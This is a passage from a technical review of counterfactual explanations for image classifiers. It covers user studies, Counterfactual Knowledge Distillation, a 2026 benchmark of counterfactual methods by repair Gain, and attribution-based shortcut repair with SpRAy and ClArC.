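Two older experiments also found little or no clear benefit from contrasting examples. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, seeing other people's drawings of the same object improved participants' understanding, but similar drawings of different objects did not. In a study by Goyal and colleagues, accuracy was 77.8% with highlighted regions that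 distinguish two classes, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation, but the 26 participants were too few to establish any difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactuals beat heatmaps, and Sixt and colleagues found that they only matched sorted examples. These results can both hold if heatmaps help people less than sorted examples do, which the results on nearest training examples also suggest. Counterfactuals therefore look more useful in a study that compares them only with heatmaps than in one that also includes plain examples.

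The two studies also used different standards for correct answers. Sixt and colleagues had measured what their classifier used. Mertes and colleagues assumed that theirs used cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the training labels. If that classifier also relied on a shortcut near the abdomen, a participant who mentioned the abdomen would have been right but received no points.

The prediction tasks also differ. Alqaraawi and colleagues showed maps only for the examples, so participants had to apply what they had learned to a new photograph. Mertes and colleagues showed an explanation of the image whose label participants had to predict. The first task is much harder and closer to the situation of someone who has to anticipate a classifier's mistakes.

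Ratings of satisfaction and trust can't replace such tests. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which counterfactuals did not improve users' knowledge and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals on tables of data instead of images. Interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of one altered case, significantly improved understanding over a control group, but ordinary counterfactuals did not. The rows of gradually changing animals in the study by Sixt and colleagues are a rough visual equivalent of interval counterfactuals.

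Other recent studies still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how convincing a map is. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-ups of a bird classifier to study a more active design, in which people choose a different attribute and see how the image and the prediction change. This would let users test their own guesses, although the study was exploratory.

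The size of the edit matters too. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 people to alter misclassified handwritten digits so that a program would label them correctly. People made larger changes than the algorithms did, and their digits looked more like typical examples of the correct digit. Mertes and colleagues also trained their generator to produce edited images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, so that non-experts could easily see the difference. Such edits are easier to read, but they exaggerate how much has to change before the decision flips.

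### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Repairing a classifier can ask less of people than describing how it works. In Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a person only has to say whether an edit changed the feature that defines the class. Each round has four steps:

1. A counterfactual method edits images until the classifier changes its decision.
2. A teacher, who may be a person, compares each edited image with the original. An edit that changed the defining feature is a true counterfactual, and an edit that changed only something else is a false one.
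3. The program adds the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels.
4. It fine-tunes the classifier on the enlarged collection.

Suppose a classifier stops calling a woman blond when an edit gives her a beard, although her hair is as light as before. The teacher marks the edit as a false counterfactual, and the edited picture becomes a new training example of blond hair. CelebA lacks such examples because it has very few blond men. The original version of the method, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also added the true counterfactuals with their new labels, but the version from October 2026 discards them.

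A classifier with two weights shows why the added pictures help. Let $h$ be 1 for blond hair and −1 for dark hair, let $m$ be 1 for a female-looking face and −1 for a male-looking one, and let the score for "blond" be $w_h h + w_m m$. If the training data contain only blond women and dark-haired men, any weights with $w_h + w_m > 0$ classify everyone correctly. The weights $(1, 2)$, which rely mostly on the face, do as well as $(2, 1)$. Adding an edited picture with $h = 1$ and $m = -1$, labelled "blond", requires

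$$w_h - w_m > 0,$$

so the hair now has to count for more than the face. The classifier may still use the face a little. A stronger edit, with $m = -3$, would require $w_h > 3 w_m$.

The results depend on the teacher. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared several teachers on the synthetic images of squares. A human teacher improved the classifier, and an oracle (a network trained on data without the shortcut) improved it most. A teacher that answered at random lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

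CFKD selects the best version of the classifier by the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. It doesn't use accuracy on held-out images because those images often contain the shortcut too. The share of accepted counterfactuals should rise as the classifier comes to rely on the right feature.

The choice of counterfactual method also matters, particularly when the shortcut has no specific location. When the shortcut was a copyright tag in the corner, ACE and the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer raised the average accuracy across groups to 79.4% and 79.6%, respectively. When the shortcut was the brightness of the background or the staining of a tissue slide, ACE brought no improvement, which fits its tendency to edit small areas.

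### The October 2026 benchmark

Bender and colleagues used CFKD in October 2026 to compare counterfactual methods by how well their edits repair a classifier. They used three image datasets, each with a strong shortcut. Square contains the synthetic squares, and its shortcut is the brightness of the background. CelebA-Blond contains the faces, and its shortcut is sex. In Camelyon17, the classifier has to find tumours in tissue, and the shortcut is the hospital that supplied the slide.

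The shortcut matched the label in 98% of training images in the first two collections and in all of them in the third. The test images contained equal numbers from the four groups formed by class and shortcut. The benchmark averages the accuracies of these groups to get $A$, the average group accuracy, and defines

$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

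A classifier that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy has halved its error rate, so its Gain is 50. A negative Gain means the repair made the classifier less accurate.

The table gives the Gain for five of the six methods. The figures after ± are standard deviations over four runs, and the other results come from a single run.

| Method | Square | CelebA-Blond | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
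| DiME | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

A method can score well on one quality measure and still do poorly on another, as the diffusion autoencoder did on CelebA-Blond. There, 95.4% of its flips also fooled a separately trained imitation of the classifier, close to the best result of any method. Yet its average Gain was only 5.0, and it varied so much between runs that the average can't be meaningfully distinguished from zero. This is probably because its edits change hair colour, sex and makeup together. A teacher who sees that the hair has changed accepts the edit as true, so the picture is never added to the training data.

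The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer did best on Square, where the two features occupy separate regions, and DiDAE did best on CelebA-Blond, where the features overlap. DiDAE's lead on Camelyon17 was within the variation between its runs. Bender and colleagues built DiDAE, and Bender was also the first author of the papers on the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer and CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

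The results also depend on the set-up. In the 2025 experiments, CFKD with DiME left the accuracy on Square at 51.1%, the same as before the repair. A year later, DiME achieved a Gain of 69.1 on a similar version of the task. ACE averaged 38.8 on Square in the newer benchmark, with an equally large standard deviation.

For the results in the table, the teacher was an oracle network that judged every edit. Someone who has such a network has little need to repair the faulty classifier. Bender and colleagues therefore also tried doing without the oracle, by looking at a collage of edits for each DiDAE direction and giving the whole direction one label. On Square this worked as well as the oracle (a Gain of 80.1 against 79.2 in the same run). On CelebA-Blond the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9, because the directions there separate the features less cleanly.

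One advantage of Gain is that its final measurement uses real images the classifier has not seen. The classifier learns nothing from an edit that fools it with a meaningless pattern, so such an edit can't produce a high Gain. But Gain measures how useful the edits are as training data, and correctly labelled pictures of blond men would help this classifier wherever they came from. A high Gain therefore doesn't show that a person who looked at the edits understood the classifier. Bender and colleagues call the measure coarse and dependent on the teacher, and propose a blinded study with human viewers as future work.

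### Repair guided by attribution maps

Attribution maps can guide repairs too. One approach penalises a classifier during training when its attribution map highlights regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. This can work for a copyright tag, but not for a colour cast, because there is no specific region to mark.

Another approach, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), clusters a large number of maps by similarity, in the hope that images on which the classifier uses a shortcut will form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with handwritten zeros, half of which were red. The maps fell into two clusters, one for zeros the classifier recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape. SpRAy can also cluster attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where colour and texture may be represented separately even though they share the same pixels.

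The clusters tell the developer which images contain the shortcut. A method called P-ClArC then estimates the shortcut's direction $v$, a list of numbers of length 1, in the network's internal features. It replaces the part of each image's features $a$ that lies along this direction with the average for images without the shortcut, $\bar{a}$:

$$a' = a - v v^{\top} a + v v^{\top} \bar{a}.$$

If $v = (0, 1)$ and $\bar{a} = (1, 0)$, an image with features $(3, 2)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, and the shortcut no longer reaches the later layers. This can damage the classifier if the true feature lies partly along $v$. A related method, RR-ClArC, instead penalises the classifier for responding to $v$.

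In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared these methods with CFKD. The table gives average group accuracy in percent. In the last row, the classifier judges the stage of ovarian follicles, which contain egg cells, and the shortcut is follicle size.

| Task | Before repair | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, with copyright tag | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
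| Blond hair | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, and RR-ClArC did best on Camelyon17. But the comparison doesn't test whether attribution maps would have found the shortcut, because the researchers gave both ClArC methods correct labels for it. CFKD received no such labels, but its oracle teacher had learned from data without the shortcut and supplied much of the same information.

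Results were similar in the October 2026 benchmark. On Square, both ClArC methods had a Gain of 56.2, compared with 80.1 for CFKD with DiDAE's edits. On photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the shortcut is the animal's surroundings, the Gains were −5.0 for P-ClArC, 10.7 for RR-ClArC and 16.3 for CFKD. The two ClArC figures for the photographs come from the earlier experiments, so this comparison is less direct.

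Delzer and Bender also used SpRAy to supply labels for the methods that need shortcut labels. They found that SpRAy worked poorly for complex features and very small groups, which are common when a shortcut is strong. CFKD was the most consistently effective method in their comparison.

### Repairing the freight-car classifier

Bender and colleagues also repaired the freight-car classifier, after DiDAE's search showed that it relied on railway tracks. The paper's first author acted as the teacher, looking at pairs of original and edited images and marking the "tracks" direction as spurious. One round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6.

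This improvement is very small in absolute terms. The average weights four groups equally, and the classifier had mislabelled one of the 28 images of freight cars with tracks. Correcting that one image would raise the average by about 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the reported improvement. The experiment shows that a person can carry out the procedure without an oracle or group labels, but it provides little evidence about how much the repair helps.

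The evidence is clearer for the fireboat classifier, which had a planted water-jet shortcut. The same procedure raised its average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%, a Gain of 58.4. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, which is consistent with the classifier depending less on the jet. This was also an easier case, because the researchers had planted the shortcut using the same dictionary direction that the search later recovered.
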